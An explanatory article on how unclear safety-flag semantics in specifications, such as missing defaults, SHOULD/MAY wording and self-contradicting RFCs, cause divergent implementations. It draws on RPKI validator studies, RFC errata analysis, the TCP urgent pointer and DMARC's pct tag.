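# How ambiguous or inverted safety flags in specifications cause divergent implementations

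## What are safety flags, and how do implementations diverge?

A safety flag is a software field or setting whose value determines whether a protection applies. For example, a flag may control whether a program checks a website's certificate, or whether an AI agent needs a person's approval before it deletes a file. Separate developers often write the programs that set and read a flag, sharing only the specification that defines it. If the specification is unclear about what the flag means or what to do when it is missing, two programs can both follow it and still protect their users differently.

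Suppose a specification for a file-sharing service defines an field called `disable_check` as "true or false, optional; turns off the malware scan of the attached file," but doesn't define what happens when a message omits the field. Program A stores the field in a variable of the same name. Its programming language sets true-or-false variables to false by default, so the scan runs when the field is missing. Program B's programmer dislikes the double negative and stores the opposite value in a variable called `run_check`, which becomes true when a message contains `disable_check: false`. This variable also starts as false, so when the field is missing, the file opens without a scan.

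Both programmers treated a missing value as false, but one applied that default to the flag and the other to its negation. Their programs agree whenever the sender writes true or false, so a test that tries only those two values will pass. They disagree when the message omits the flag, which may well be the most common case because the field is optional.

### Specifications, RFCs and errata

A specification is a document that states how software must behave so that independent programs work together. An implementation is a program written to follow it, so A and B are two implementations of one specification. In formal methods, the mathematical study of whether programs are correct, "specification" has the stricter sense of an unambiguous description with a precise meaning, as Basin, Foster and colleagues explain in *It Takes a Village* (2025). Network engineers work mostly from prose, with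 diagrams and pseudocode, and often from a reference implementation, a sample program that others test their own programs against. Because engineers update the sample program more often than the document, the code frequently becomes the specification in practice. A newcomer unsure about `disable_check` would probably look at what an existing program does and inherit its author's choice.

Much of the Internet runs on specifications from a single series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs). The series began in 1969 and now holds more than 9,000 documents. Most come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and according to the IETF's *About RFCs*, developers and network operators adopt them voluntarily. Some RFCs are experimental or merely informative rather than standards. The RFC Editor's *What Is an RFC?* states that an RFC's contents do not change after publication, so rewording a badly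 worded flag requires another RFC that updates or replaces the original.

Short of that, someone can report an erratum, which is a correction to a published RFC. Reviewers mark each report as Verified, Rejected or Held for Document Update (RFC Editor, *Errata in RFCs*). A verified erratum is not added to the plain-text, PDF or XML copies of the RFC, so a programmer who works from one of those may never see it. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves the IETF's documents, also restricts errata to errors that were present at publication. IESG (2021) guidance is to verify a technical correction when it has a clear resolution in line with the original intent, and to send significant clarifications back to the technical community. If `disable_check` appeared in an RFC whose drafters never discussed a default, there would be no original intent to restore, and the repair would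 have to wait for a new document.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

RFCs use a small set of capitalized words to show how strict each requirement is. Bradner (1997) defined these words in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (RFC 2119). MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but needs to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an item that is truly optional.

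Two programs can treat a SHOULD differently and both conform to the specification. Suppose the invented specification adds, "If `disable_check` is absent, the receiver SHOULD scan the file." Program A scans. Program B's developer, who writes for cheap phones, considers the battery drain and decides not to scan. The sender can't know which behavior to expect. In guidance first published in March 2025, the IESG writes that SHOULD presents "a choice to the reader", so specification writers ought to explain what happens if the reader doesn't follow the recommendation and why that is worse (IESG, 2025). The guidance also rules out using SHOULD only to avoid committing to a MUST.

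The key word MAY also creates an obligation. Under Bradner's definition, a program that omits an option MUST still be prepared to work with one that includes it, and the reverse. Thomson (2025), in *Simplified Language for Specifying Interoperability*, argues that every MAY for one party is a MUST for the others, because every recipient has to handle the presence and absence of an optional field equally well. This point does not depend on Thomson's wider proposal that specifications need no key word except MUST, which was an individual draft that expired in January 2026. The word "optional" in the definition of `disable_check` gives the sender a choice and the receiver a duty, but the definition does not state what that duty is.

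Bradner had written only that the key words are "often capitalized", which left readers unsure whether a lower-case "must" had its special meaning. Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174), settled that the special meanings apply only in capitals. Leiba also makes clear that a sentence with no key word can still be binding, so a programmer who builds a checklist by searching for MUST will miss requirements such as "The receiver scans the file". Bradner warned that the security effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD can be very subtle, and urged authors to explain them, since most implementers were not present for the discussions behind the text.

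### Polarity, default and the five states of a flag

A flag's polarity is which of its values, true or false, is protective. The protective value is false for `disable_check` and would be true for a flag named `require_check`. The default is the value a receiver must assume when the flag is absent. A specification can get the polarity right but omit the default, as the invented specification does.

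A true-or-false flag looks as though it has two states, but a receiver can meet five. Suppose that Program A skips the scan only for the exact value true, and Program B runs it only for the exact value false:

| What the message holds | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| true | no scan | no scan |
| false | scan | scan |
| absent: the field is not there | scan | no scan |
| null: the field is there, explicitly empty | scan | no scan |
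| unrecognized: for example, the word "off" | scan | no scan |

In JSON, a text format that many programs use to exchange data, leaving a field out is different from setting it to null. The *null* entry in the reference for JSON Schema, a language for describing what a JSON message may contain, makes this distinction explicit. Companies have opposite rules about whether the difference should carry meaning. The retailer Zalando requires null and absent properties to have the same meaning, while the software company Hypatos requires its programmers to distinguish them. Both forbid null for true-or-false fields, which removes the problem for flags if programmers follow the rule.

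Not everyone has such a rule. In April 2026, Nylas, whose APIs handle calendars and contacts, corrected its documentation for a group of fields that could be null although the published types did not allow it (Nylas, 2026). One of these fields was a negatively named flag, `disable_emails`. The corrected descriptions explain what null means in each field and which default to apply, such as treating null as false.

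Programs do not necessarily apply the defaults written in a specification. In JSON Schema, the `default` keyword is an annotation, and according to JSON Schema's *Annotations*, validators do not use it to fill in missing values. Some other tools do. According to its *Default values* documentation, php-json-schema-model-generator inserts the default when a property is absent but leaves an explicit null unchanged. Two teams that feed the same schema to different tools can therefore end up with different values for the same missing flag.

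"Unrecognized" covers both values and whole fields that the receiver does not know. An example of an unknown field comes from RPKI, the system in which network operators sign statements about who may announce which Internet addresses. RPKI certificates follow a general format that permits many optional fields, and the RPKI standard does not specify what a program should do with a field it does not list. *RPKI* (2024) reports that developers of different implementations, when asked about this, disagreed about how to interpret the omission.

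### Gaps and forks

"Unclear" is a loose word for all this. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, whose tool SPECLENS searches network standards for cases without a settled outcome, offer an exact definition. They model a protocol as a set of state machines. A state machine reduces a program to the situations it can be in, its states, and the messages that move it from one state to the next. Let s be the current state and m a message that can arrive in it, and let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the text allows. The number of members in that set decides the matter:

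- one member: the case is well specified;
- no members: the case is a gap, because the text has no rule for it;
- two or more members: the case is a fork, because the text permits incompatible behaviors.

In the invented example, s is "file received, not yet opened" and m is a request to open the file that lacks `disable_check`. The original one-line definition has no rule for that message, so the set is empty and the case is a gap. The program still has to do something when the message arrives, so each implementer makes up a rule. Adding the SHOULD sentence gives the set two members, "opened after a scan" and "opened without a scan", which turns the gap into a fork. Changing SHOULD to MUST leaves only one member in the set.

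Real standards contain both gaps and forks. In a 5G network, one part of a base station can ask another to release a phone's connection. The standard covers stray entries in one list that the request may carry, but it has a gap because no rule covers a request that names a connection the receiving part does not hold. The Domain Name System, which turns names into network addresses, has a fork. A server that accepts an update to its records must advance a serial number, but the RFC does not specify by how much. When Dang and colleagues sent one update containing three changes to several server programs, BIND and Knot advanced the number by one, and Technitium advanced it by three.

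To repair a gap, somebody has to write the missing rule, while a fork needs tighter wording or a way for the two programs to agree explicitly on which behavior they will use. Not every gap or fork is worth repairing. Dang and colleagues set aside cases that no sequence of messages can reach, and cases where every permitted reading leads to the same observable result. They also compare the replies that programs send, since two programs can reach the same state and report it differently.

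### Coding mistakes and deliberate freedom

Divergence alone does not show that the text is at fault, because sometimes the text is clear and a programmer got it wrong. GCVE's *fast-jwt accepts unknown `crit` header extensions* (2026) records one such mistake in fast-jwt, a library that handles JSON Web Tokens, small pieces of data that websites commonly use to recognize a logged-in user. A token can list extensions as critical, and under RFC 7515 a receiver that does not understand one of them MUST reject the token. Fast-jwt accepted such tokens in versions up to 6.1.0.

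In other cases the drafters left a choice open deliberately. Basin and colleagues observe that standards bodies often keep their texts vague to leave more room for innovation. Bradner told authors not to impose a particular method where interoperation does not depend on it. Counting next states cannot distinguish deliberate freedom from an oversight, because both produce the same fork, and Dang and colleagues leave a human reader to judge intent. When Dang and colleagues let two language models search whole specifications without guidance, about a third of the 530 reported faults were choices the standard left open deliberately. In one report, a model flagged the rules on traffic priority as faulty while quoting the clause that leaves that decision to the network operator.

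*The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), a study of the RPKI standards, judges flexibility in a specification by its effect rather than the drafters' intent. Flexibility is acceptable only if independent programs given the same input still reach equivalent results in everything that bears on security; otherwise, the specification is flawed. By this test, leaving the default for `disable_check` open is a flaw even if the drafters chose to do so carefully. The test suits RPKI, which exists to give the same answer everywhere, but is arguably too strict for a setting that affects only its owner's device. It seems right, however, when one party sends a flag and relies on another to act on it, because the sender needs to know what the receiver will do.

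### Failing open and failing closed

A flag can also call for a check that the program cannot complete, for example because a scanner has crashed or a server does not answer. The program fails open if it allows the action anyway, and fails closed if it refuses. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as falling back after an error to a less secure state than others available. Programs are usually designed this way to keep things working and to save on administration and support. The entry's example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the machine that should receive it. If its address table overflows, the switch may start sending traffic to every attached machine, including an eavesdropper's. GCVE also files the fast-jwt fault under CWE-636.

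The fail-closed choice is not always obvious. An RPKI program that downloads a batch of files may find that one does not match its expected fingerprint. As *The Fault in Our Drafts* notes, the relevant RFC does not define what the program should do next. Each developer therefore has to decide whether to ignore that file, which leaves the program with an incomplete set of records, or abandon the whole update, which leaves it with an old set.

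A program's default doesn't determine what it does after an error. Program A scans whenever `disable_check` is absent, but it can still fail open. If the scanner crashes and the program was written to continue after errors, the file opens unscanned. A specification therefore needs a rule for scanner crashes as well as a default for messages without the flag.

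## How often is the specification at fault?

*The Fault in Our Drafts*, published in May 2026, is the first study to separate flawed specification text from programmers' mistakes across a whole system, in this case RPKI. Earlier work had documented 52 vulnerabilities in RPKI software, and the research team attributes 24 of them (46%) to the RFCs.

### What RPKI does

Networks on the Internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses, or prefixes, they can reach. BGP cannot check these announcements, so a network can announce someone else's prefix, by accident or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for its holder. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) makes this check possible by letting the holder of a prefix publish a signed authorization that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks run a validator, a program that downloads these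 authorizations from about 100 repositories, checks their signatures and certificates, and passes a list of the valid ones to the routers.

RPKI certificates cover more than 55% of prefixes, and about 30% of networks check announcements against them. If a validator wrongly discards an authorization, the prefix loses its protection in every network that runs that validator, and the holder may not notice.

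Routinator (72%), rpki-client (21%) and Fort (5%) account for nearly all validator use. Their developers must follow about 50 RFCs, many of which amend one another or borrow rules from older standards.

### From faults back to the text

The team began with faults that others had reported in working software and traced them back to the specification's wording. They collected 35 from research papers, 40 from CVE (a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) and 66 from the validators' bug trackers on GitHub, then merged reports that described the same problem.

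To find new faults, the team extended a fuzzer (a program that generates test inputs automatically) from *The CURE To Vulnerabilities in RPKI Validation* (2023). The fuzzer altered RPKI files but kept them well formed enough to get past the first stage of reading. It gave about 20 million of these files to all three validators and compared the results. After one minute, more than 99% of the differences repeated earlier ones, so the team wrote software to group differences that had the same cause. A crawler also downloaded the repositories' live contents, more than 400,000 files, and checked how the repositories behaved.

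The researchers did the last step by hand. For each fault, they searched the RFCs for the relevant passages, judged whether the wording had contributed, and built a test case to see what each validator did.

| Source of the faults | Faults after merging | Related to an RFC | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 35 | 23 | 66% |
| CVE entries | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| GitHub bug reports | 49 | 23 | 47% |
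| Fuzzing | 61 | 23 | 38% |
| Crawl of live repositories | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Some faults appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. The fuzzing row is the most informative about current software, because all but one of its 61 inconsistencies were new. The team traced 23 of them to flaws in the RFCs. In the other 38, the rule was clear and at least one validator did not follow it. Most of these were omitted checks. In 20 cases a validator did not enforce a limit on a value, and in 16 it tolerated content that the RFCs forbid.

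For CVE entries, the paper's introduction attributes 7 of 32 faults to flawed requirements, but its table of sources marks 12 of 32 as RFC-related. Both figures start from the same 40 catalogue entries, which became 32 faults after merging. The method section treats every RFC-related fault as the result of a flaw in the text, so a looser meaning of "related" probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper does not reconcile the numbers, so the share is either 22% or 38%.

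### Twelve problems in the RFCs

The team reduced the RFC-related faults to 12 problems in the text, eight of them previously unreported, and sorted them into five kinds: unspecified cases, vague wording, conflicting requirements, rules scattered over several documents, and requirements infeasible in practice.

An unspecified case is a gap, as defined earlier. The RFC on repository updates, for instance, has no rule for an update that lists the same entry twice. Routinator discards the update and downloads a full copy of the repository, rpki-client switches to an older download protocol, and Fort ignores the duplicate. Vague wording produces forks. For example, one RFC proposes a maximum length for chains of repositories but suggests no number, and the validators' default limits are 11, 30 and 31.

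When a requirement is infeasible, the text permits only one behavior and programmers reject it, so the requirement is neither a gap nor a fork. All RPKI files must use one strict form of encoding, but none of the three validators enforces this. If they did, 1,952 prefixes would lose their protection because of files that are otherwise valid.

One of the 12 problems had a large effect on live data. The RFC that defines RPKI certificates forbids any "field" it does not list but never defines the word. Certificates for Amazon's prefixes had an organization name inside the field that identifies the issuer. Fort's developers read the name as a forbidden addition, so Fort treated more than 6,000 Amazon prefixes as unprotected. Routinator accepted the same certificates. The Amazon case was resolved after researchers disclosed it, but the RFC still does not define "field", and rpki-client has since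 adopted Fort's reading.

Most of the disagreements currently have no such effect. The team ran the three validators side by side every 15 minutes and found that their lists usually differed, mainly because files had changed between downloads. Only two causes persisted, one affecting up to five authorizations and the other affecting 11. The rest would appear only if an operator published a file that triggers them, which could happen through an ordinary change that the RFCs allow.

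### Certificate extensions that "MUST be absent"

RPKI certificates use X.509, the same general format as website certificates. An issuer can add optional extensions to an X.509 certificate, each with a safety flag that marks it as critical or non-critical. Under the general rules, a program must reject a certificate if it does not recognize a critical extension, but it may ignore a non-critical extension it does not recognize.

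*A Profile for X.509 PKIX Resource Certificates* (RFC 6487; Huston, Loomans and Michaelson, 2012) adapts the X.509 certificate format to RPKI. Its introduction requires that extensions the document does not mention "MUST be absent". Its section on extensions repeats the general rule that a program may ignore a non-critical extension it does not recognize. A certificate with an unlisted, non-critical extension therefore violates the first rule, but the second appears to let a validator accept it.

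A later section, on future changes to the format, requires validators to reject certificates with prohibited extensions. Without that requirement, a reader could reconcile the two rules by applying the first to issuers and the second to validators. The design notes, which are explicitly non-binding, explain that an extension the validator does not understand might affect whether the certificate is valid. A programmer who stops at the section on extensions will probably accept a certificate that one who reads to the end would probably reject.

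David Mandelberg reported the contradiction in March 2012, a month after publication, and proposed a sentence that would require validators to reject any unlisted extension. The reviewer rejected the report in May 2013 because it was a technical change that needed the IETF's consensus process, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012). The contradiction is still there. *RPKI CRL Number Handling* (Snijders, 2025) updated the same RFC and incorporated a different erratum that Mandelberg had reported, but its listed changes do not include the rule on extensions.

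When the team behind *The Fault in Our Drafts* tested extensions that RPKI does not list, the validators behaved as follows:

| Unlisted extension | Routinator | rpki-client | Fort |
|---|---|---|---|
| non-critical and well formed | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| the same extension twice | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| value that a program cannot decode | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| critical, but known to the OpenSSL library | rejects | accepts | rejects |

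All three validators take the lenient reading on the exact point where the sentences conflict. They diverge on neighboring cases. For instance, the general X.509 rules for the Internet forbid a repeated extension, but RFC 6487 does not explain how that rule combines with the permission to ignore extensions. The result in the last row has a different cause. Rpki-client leaves its first check to OpenSSL, a general-purpose security library. OpenSSL recognizes the extension, so the certificate passes even though rpki-client itself cannot process it.

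Mandelberg's sentence would have required rejection in all four rows, because every extension in the table is unlisted. This is fairly strong evidence that the specification's text contributed to the divergence, though it doesn't prove that the programmers would have followed the sentence.

### A requirement to continue after a failed check

Validators download updates over HTTPS, the protocol that also secures websites. An HTTPS server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and a program normally ends the connection if the certificate is invalid. *The RPKI Repository Delta Protocol (RRDP)* (RFC 8182; Bruijnzeels, 2017) instead requires validators to fail open. A validator SHOULD check the certificate and log any problem, but it "MUST continue to retrieve the data in case of errors".

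The reason is that RPKI files carry their own signatures, so an impostor posing as a repository cannot forge an authorization and can only withhold files or replay old ones. Certificate errors often come from harmless configuration mistakes, and a validator that stopped at each one would lose good data. Slides from the IETF working group show that an earlier draft had SHOULD in this sentence, which the published version strengthened to MUST.

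The surrounding text makes the rule less certain. It allows developers to offer a setting that lets operators accept untrusted connections to a particular server once they know the cause of the error. That setting would have no purpose if validators always continued. The passage ends with permission to "deviate from the validation steps". A developer who prefers to stop might rely on this, although the reason given, that the security of RPKI files doesn't depend on HTTPS, suggests the permission is meant for checking less.

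The team set up test repositories with a self-signed HTTPS certificate, an expired one, a malformed one and none at all. None of the three validators continued. In a March 2026 forum thread, *Routinator with lab TAL fails to snyc via RRDP*, an operator whose test server used a self-signed certificate learned that Routinator would reject it until they added the matching root certificate by hand.

One older validator, from RIPE NCC, the Internet address registry for Europe and nearby regions, did continue, and it received a CVE entry for doing so. NIST's *CVE-2020-16163 Detail* (2020) describes downloads that proceed without a valid HTTPS certificate as a way to bypass access restrictions or disrupt routing. The entry is marked "Disputed", and a note records the objection that RFC 8182 intentionally permits the behavior. The RFC in fact requires it, using the key word MUST. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-16163*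 (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.1 out of 10, or critical. This seems high for a weakness that lets an attacker withhold or replay data but not forge it.

This case shows that "fault" can mean different things. The RIPE NCC program followed the RFC and was catalogued as vulnerable, while the three current programs all depart from the RFC in the same way. The team counts the rule among its 12 specification problems because, it argues, implementers will not follow a requirement that contradicts the purpose of HTTPS if it brings too little benefit. The benefit was small when the team measured it in January 2025. Of the 65 HTTPS certificates collected from repositories, 62 were valid, two had expired and one was self-signed.

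Programmers also ignore rules that nobody disputes. RFC 8182 requires each update file to begin with a particular identifier, called an XML namespace. No file in the crawl had it in the required place, but the system still works because the validators do not enforce the rule.

### What the errata show

RPKI is one unusually complicated system. *RFCScope* (Pawagi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked more broadly, at errata in the 1,480 RFCs published between January 2014 and January 2025 on the IETF's Standards Track, the category for protocols intended for wide use. Of the 1,165 errata reports on these RFCs, the researchers sorted by hand the 273 that reviewers had classed as technical and verified.

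| Group | Kind of error | Errata |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency (202) | explicit contradiction | 119 |
| | contradiction that a reader has to infer | 70 |
| | conflict with common technical knowledge | 13 |
| Under-specification (37) | undefined term | 7 |
| | missing case or constraint, noticed through implementation | 15 |
| | detail missing in one place but inferable from another | 10 |
| | wrong or missing reference | 5 |
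| Other (34) | editorial error | 15 |
| | matter for IANA, which keeps the registries of protocol numbers | 13 |
| | suggestion or proposal | 6 |

The 34 errata in the last group do not affect what a protocol means, even though reviewers had classed them as technical. Errata in the other two groups range from trivial to serious. One RFC allowed address prefix lengths of up to 128, while the RFC it cited allowed at most 96. Another required reports on every "active" source without defining "active". RFC 8152 stated that a message authentication code (a tag computed with a secret key that sender and receiver share) can prove the sender's identity to a third party. The correction replaces "can" with "cannot".

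Inconsistencies make up 74% of the sample and under-specifications 14%, but the ratio in the standards themselves may be different, because the errata process is better suited to contradictions than to omissions. A contradiction is visible in the text, and often one of the two passages is obviously right. A missing case is harder to notice and may require a new decision, which can be published in a new RFC without ever appearing among the errata. In May 2026, for example, the IETF (2026) published an RFC on what to do when the serial number of a certain RPKI file reaches its maximum, because the earlier RFC did not cover this case.

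The RFCScope tool found a more even split between inconsistencies and under-specifications than there was in the errata. Like SPECLENS, it uses language models to search standards for faults. It gathers the relevant passages from the documents an RFC cites, divides the RFC into sections, and has OpenAI's o3-mini, a model since superseded, look for each kind of inconsistency and under-specification listed in the table. The same model then checks the reasoning in a second pass. Pawagi and colleagues ran the tool on the 20 most recent RFCs about the Domain Name System. The first pass produced 281 reports, the second reduced them to 137, and two people then accepted 31, of which 17 were inconsistencies and 14 were under-specifications. The tool searched for each group separately, which may have evened out the numbers, but the difference from the errata is still large.

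The paper reports that the RFCs' authors have confirmed eight of the 31 findings, but "confirmed" covers three different responses:

- In three cases the authors agreed that the text was wrong, and the reports became verified errata. Two concerned a wrong name for a message or field, and the third a reference to the wrong RFC.
- In two cases they agreed that a clarification would help, though it did not qualify as an erratum.
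- In the other three they explained what the text meant and did not regard it as a problem.

So the authors acknowledged a shortcoming in five cases. Pawagi and colleagues were still contacting authors about the remaining findings.

*RFCScope* also points out that RFCs are written for specialists, who can often infer what is missing, and that language models now read specifications and generate programs from them. Text that was clear enough for specialists may need to be more precise for models. The study doesn't test this idea, because it examines documents and doesn't compare the programs that people or models write from them.

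### Can these figures give a rate?

None of these percentages is the probability that a given standard is flawed. The RPKI team started with faults and traced their causes. Their 38% for fuzzing covers only the disagreements their fuzzer found among three programs, and doesn't measure how many requirements in the 50 RFCs cause no trouble. The number of disagreements also depends on how hard people look. *RPKI*, by three of the same researchers, reported 25 in 2024, and the larger search found 61.

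Errata are filtered more strictly, because someone has to notice and report the error and a reviewer has to agree. By 2024 the RFC Editor listed ten errata reports for the RPKI certificate RFC. Reviewers had verified three, which did not include Mandelberg's report on extensions. A study limited to verified errata would therefore miss a contradiction that was still affecting validators more than a decade later.

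The RPKI figures also depend on what counts as a flaw. The team counted a passage as flawed if it led validators to different results, even if nobody could exploit the difference. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but recorded this as their main concern. They had discussed whether the RFCs had caused the divergences, or whether some were free choices by developers that did not affect security. If only faults with a lasting effect on live authorizations counted, very few of the 61 inconsistencies would have qualified in January 2025.

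The RFCScope test on Domain Name System standards comes closest to estimating a rate, because the researchers chose its 20 RFCs by topic and date, without regard to known faults. They reported at least one problem in 14 of the 20, and reviewers have so far verified an error in three. Probably between 15% and 70% of the 20 contain a logical fault, though the share could be higher if the tool missed some. Nobody has tested whether those faults lead programs to behave differently.

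## What happens when a specification contradicts itself?

The contradictory RPKI rule on certificate extensions has stood uncorrected since 2012. The standard for the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the Internet's traffic, had an older contradiction that two later RFCs corrected. Programmers ignored the correction for more than 20 years, and in 2011 the IETF changed the standard to match their programs. DMARC, an email standard, had a different problem. Receiving mail systems applied its percentage setting inconsistently, and in 2026 the IETF replaced the setting with a yes-or-no flag.

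### One byte apart

TCP delivers a stream of bytes in order, giving each byte a sequence number and sending the stream in pieces called segments. A sender can mark the stream as urgent up to a certain point. This is usually done to get an "interrupt" command past a backlog of unread data to Telnet, an early program for controlling a remote computer, according to the text of RFC 1122 in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *4.2.2.4 Urgent Pointer*.

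To mark urgent data, the sender sets the URG flag and puts a number in the urgent pointer field. The receiver adds this number to the sequence number of the segment's first byte to find where the urgent data ends. URG affects which bytes an application reads, so security monitors need to account for it even though it is not a safety flag.

RFC 793, the 1981 TCP standard, defines the urgent pointer, which marks the end of urgent data, in two incompatible ways, as *On the Implementation of the TCP Urgent Mechanism* (Gont and Yourtchenko, 2011) explains. On page 17, the pointer identifies the first byte after the urgent data. On page 56, the instructions for sending set it to one less than the next sequence number, which is the last urgent byte.

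Suppose a segment starts at sequence number 1000 and holds five bytes, all urgent, so that the last is 1004. A sender that follows page 17 points to 1005 and writes 5 in the field. A sender that follows page 56 points to 1004 and writes 4. The result depends on how the receiver reads the number:

| Sender follows | Receiver follows | Number in the field | Last urgent byte, as the receiver computes it |
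|---|---|---|---|
| page 17 | page 17 | 5 | 1004 |
| page 56 | page 56 | 4 | 1004 |
| page 17 | page 56 | 5 | 1005 |
| page 56 | page 17 | 4 | 1003 |

Either definition works if both sides use it. In the third row the receiver counts a byte of ordinary data as urgent, and in the fourth it misses the last urgent byte.

RFC 1011 stated in 1987 that page 17 was wrong. RFC 1122 updated the standard in 1989, making the last urgent byte, 1004 in the example, the official answer.

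### A correction that programmers did not adopt

Gont and Yourtchenko surveyed eight systems: FreeBSD, NetBSD, OpenBSD, Linux, Cisco's IOS, and Windows 95, 2000 and 2008. By default, all eight followed the definition on page 17, which RFC 1122 had ruled out.

The survey does not explain why, but a likely reason is compatibility. A TCP segment carries nothing to show which definition its sender used, so an implementation that switched to RFC 1122 while almost all the others stayed with page 17 would have been one byte off from them.

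Three of the systems had a setting that switched the whole machine to the RFC 1122 definition. It was called `TcpUseRFC1122UrgentPointer` in Windows 2000 and `BSDUrgent`, after the BSD family of operating systems, in Windows 95. Judging by the names, setting the first to true selected the corrected definition, while setting the second to true selected the page 17 definition.

The Linux setting, `tcp_stdurg`, changed only how the machine read incoming segments. With the setting on, a Linux machine would still write 5 in the example above, but would read an incoming 5 to mean that byte 1005 was the last urgent byte. When two programs on the same machine exchanged urgent data, the receiver could therefore identify a different last urgent byte from the one the sender had marked.

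### What an intrusion detector sees

Under the standard, urgent data should stay in its place in the stream, but by default nearly all implementations also took out the last urgent byte and gave it to the application separately. In the third row of the table, such a receiver would take out byte 1005, which is ordinary data, and leave the urgent byte 1004 in the stream. Applications can prevent this with the `SO_OOBINLINE` option, which keeps urgent data in place.

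To detect attacks in network traffic, an intrusion detection system has to reconstruct the data that the receiving application will read. It can't tell from the traffic alone which definition the receiver uses, or whether the receiver will remove a byte from the data. Its copy may therefore differ from the application's, and Gont and Yourtchenko warn that the system can miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

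After a 2001 article described how to evade detection with urgent data, some firewalls began clearing the URG flag and setting the pointer to zero. With the flag cleared, the receiver leaves every byte in the stream. This makes the stream easier to monitor, but it can break older applications, such as Telnet, that rely on the urgent signal.

### The standard follows the programs

Gont and Yourtchenko's document became RFC 6093, which changed the standard in January 2011. The RFC restored the page 17 definition because all known implementations already used it and because the choice makes no functional difference as long as both sides agree.

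RFC 6093 rejected the other common practice, delivering urgent bytes separately, although the two practices were about equally widespread. Gont and Yourtchenko call separate delivery "broken" and require any application that still uses urgent data to set `SO_OOBINLINE`. Separate delivery could lose data because many implementations had room for only one separate byte, and a new urgent byte overwrote any unread one. Some others stored every such byte without a limit, which let a sender exhaust the receiver's memory.

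Under RFC 6093, new applications SHOULD NOT use TCP's urgent mechanism, but TCP implementations MUST still support it for older applications. RFC 9293, which replaced RFC 793 and RFC 6093 in 2022, keeps this advice and the definition of the urgent pointer as pointing to the byte after the urgent data.

### DMARC's percentage tag

Email lets a sender write almost any address in the From line. DMARC allows the owner of a domain, such as example.com, to publish a policy for mail that uses the domain but fails authentication. The owner chooses one of three values for a tag called `p`:

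- `none`: no preference;
- `quarantine`: treat the message as suspicious, for example by putting it in the spam folder;
- `reject`: refuse the message.

The policy is a request, and each receiver decides whether to follow it. A strict policy blocks forgeries, but it also blocks legitimate mail that the owner has failed to authenticate properly. The original specification, RFC 7489 of March 2015, therefore had a `pct` tag for introducing a policy gradually, with a default of 100. With `p=reject; pct=10`, the owner asked receivers to reject 10% of failing messages and quarantine the rest. With `p=quarantine; pct=10`, the owner asked them to quarantine 10% and handle the rest normally.

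*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (RFC 9989; Levine and Herr, 2026) replaced the original specification on May 19, 2026 and removed the `pct` tag. In an appendix on the decision, the IETF reports that receivers usually applied the tag accurately only at 0 and 100. At other values, the errors varied widely between implementations.

The old definition of `pct` was part of the problem because it described the tag as a share of the messages in the domain owner's "mail stream", although a DMARC policy affects only the messages that fail. Todd Herr, one of the new RFC's editors, considers the tag ambiguously defined, according to EasyDMARC's *Forget DMARCbis. It's just DMARC Now*. The working group first tried to fix the wording. A draft from mid-2021 redefined `pct` as a share of failing messages and explained at length why owners could not rely on getting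 the share they requested. A draft in August 2021 removed the tag.

Better wording could not have fixed every problem with percentages. A percentage means little to a receiver that gets only a few messages. If three messages fail and the receiver rejects each with a probability of 10%, there is a 73% chance that it will reject none of them. One receiver's mail may also differ from the domain's mail as a whole, so 10% at each receiver can affect quite different kinds of messages.

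Few domain owners used the `pct` tag for its intended purpose. Working group slides from the IETF (2021) describe a set of tens of thousands of DMARC records collected in March 2021. Of these, 5,548 contained `pct`, and 5,066 of those set it to 100, the default value. Only 482 had another value.

Members of the group also disagreed about whether a partial policy was a good idea. In August 2021, Douglas Foster argued that arbitrarily blocking wanted messages just to alert a sender to its mistakes did too much harm to receivers. Vesely (2021) replied that the harm was still only a percentage of what it would be at `pct=100`. In *About DMARCbis*, Foster later called the tag's removal a personal victory, because `pct` was a request for receivers to lower their security with no gain in accuracy.

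Broadcom's support article *Emails with DMARC failure are partially actioned in Email Security.cloud* describes how a sender's setting can weaken a receiver's. Customers who have chosen an action, such as blocking, for all mail that fails DMARC may find that the product applies it to only some of those messages. This happens when the sender's record sets `pct` below 100.

### Why the IETF kept zero

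The value 0 became useful because of mailing lists, even though it applies the requested policy to no messages. A list often changes a message before passing it on, for example by adding a footer, and the changed message may then fail authentication. To avoid this, some list software replaces the author's address in the From line with the list's own.

At a November 2020 meeting, Autumn Tyr-Salvia explained that mailing lists rewrote addresses for domains with `p=quarantine` but not for those with `p=none`, according to the minutes (IETF, 2020). A domain could publish `p=quarantine; pct=0` to get the rewriting without having its mail quarantined. Its owner could then compare reports from before and after the change to estimate how much mail still passed through lists that did not rewrite addresses. Tyr-Salvia added that large customers were very wary of moving to a stricter policy without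 this step.

The working group wanted to keep this function but saw no sense in a percentage tag with only two valid values, so it created the `t` tag, for "testing", where `y` corresponds to `pct=0` and `n` to `pct=100`. The default is `n`, so omitting the tag requests the full policy.

### What t=y does

According to the definition in RFC 9989, `t=y` lowers the published policy by one level:

| Published policy | `t=n`, or no `t` tag | `t=y` |
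|---|---|---|
| `none` | none | none |
| `quarantine` | quarantine | none |
| `reject` | reject | quarantine |

By setting the flag, the domain owner also asks mail systems to apply any special handling they may have, such as rewriting the From line. The flag does not affect the reports that receivers send to the owner.

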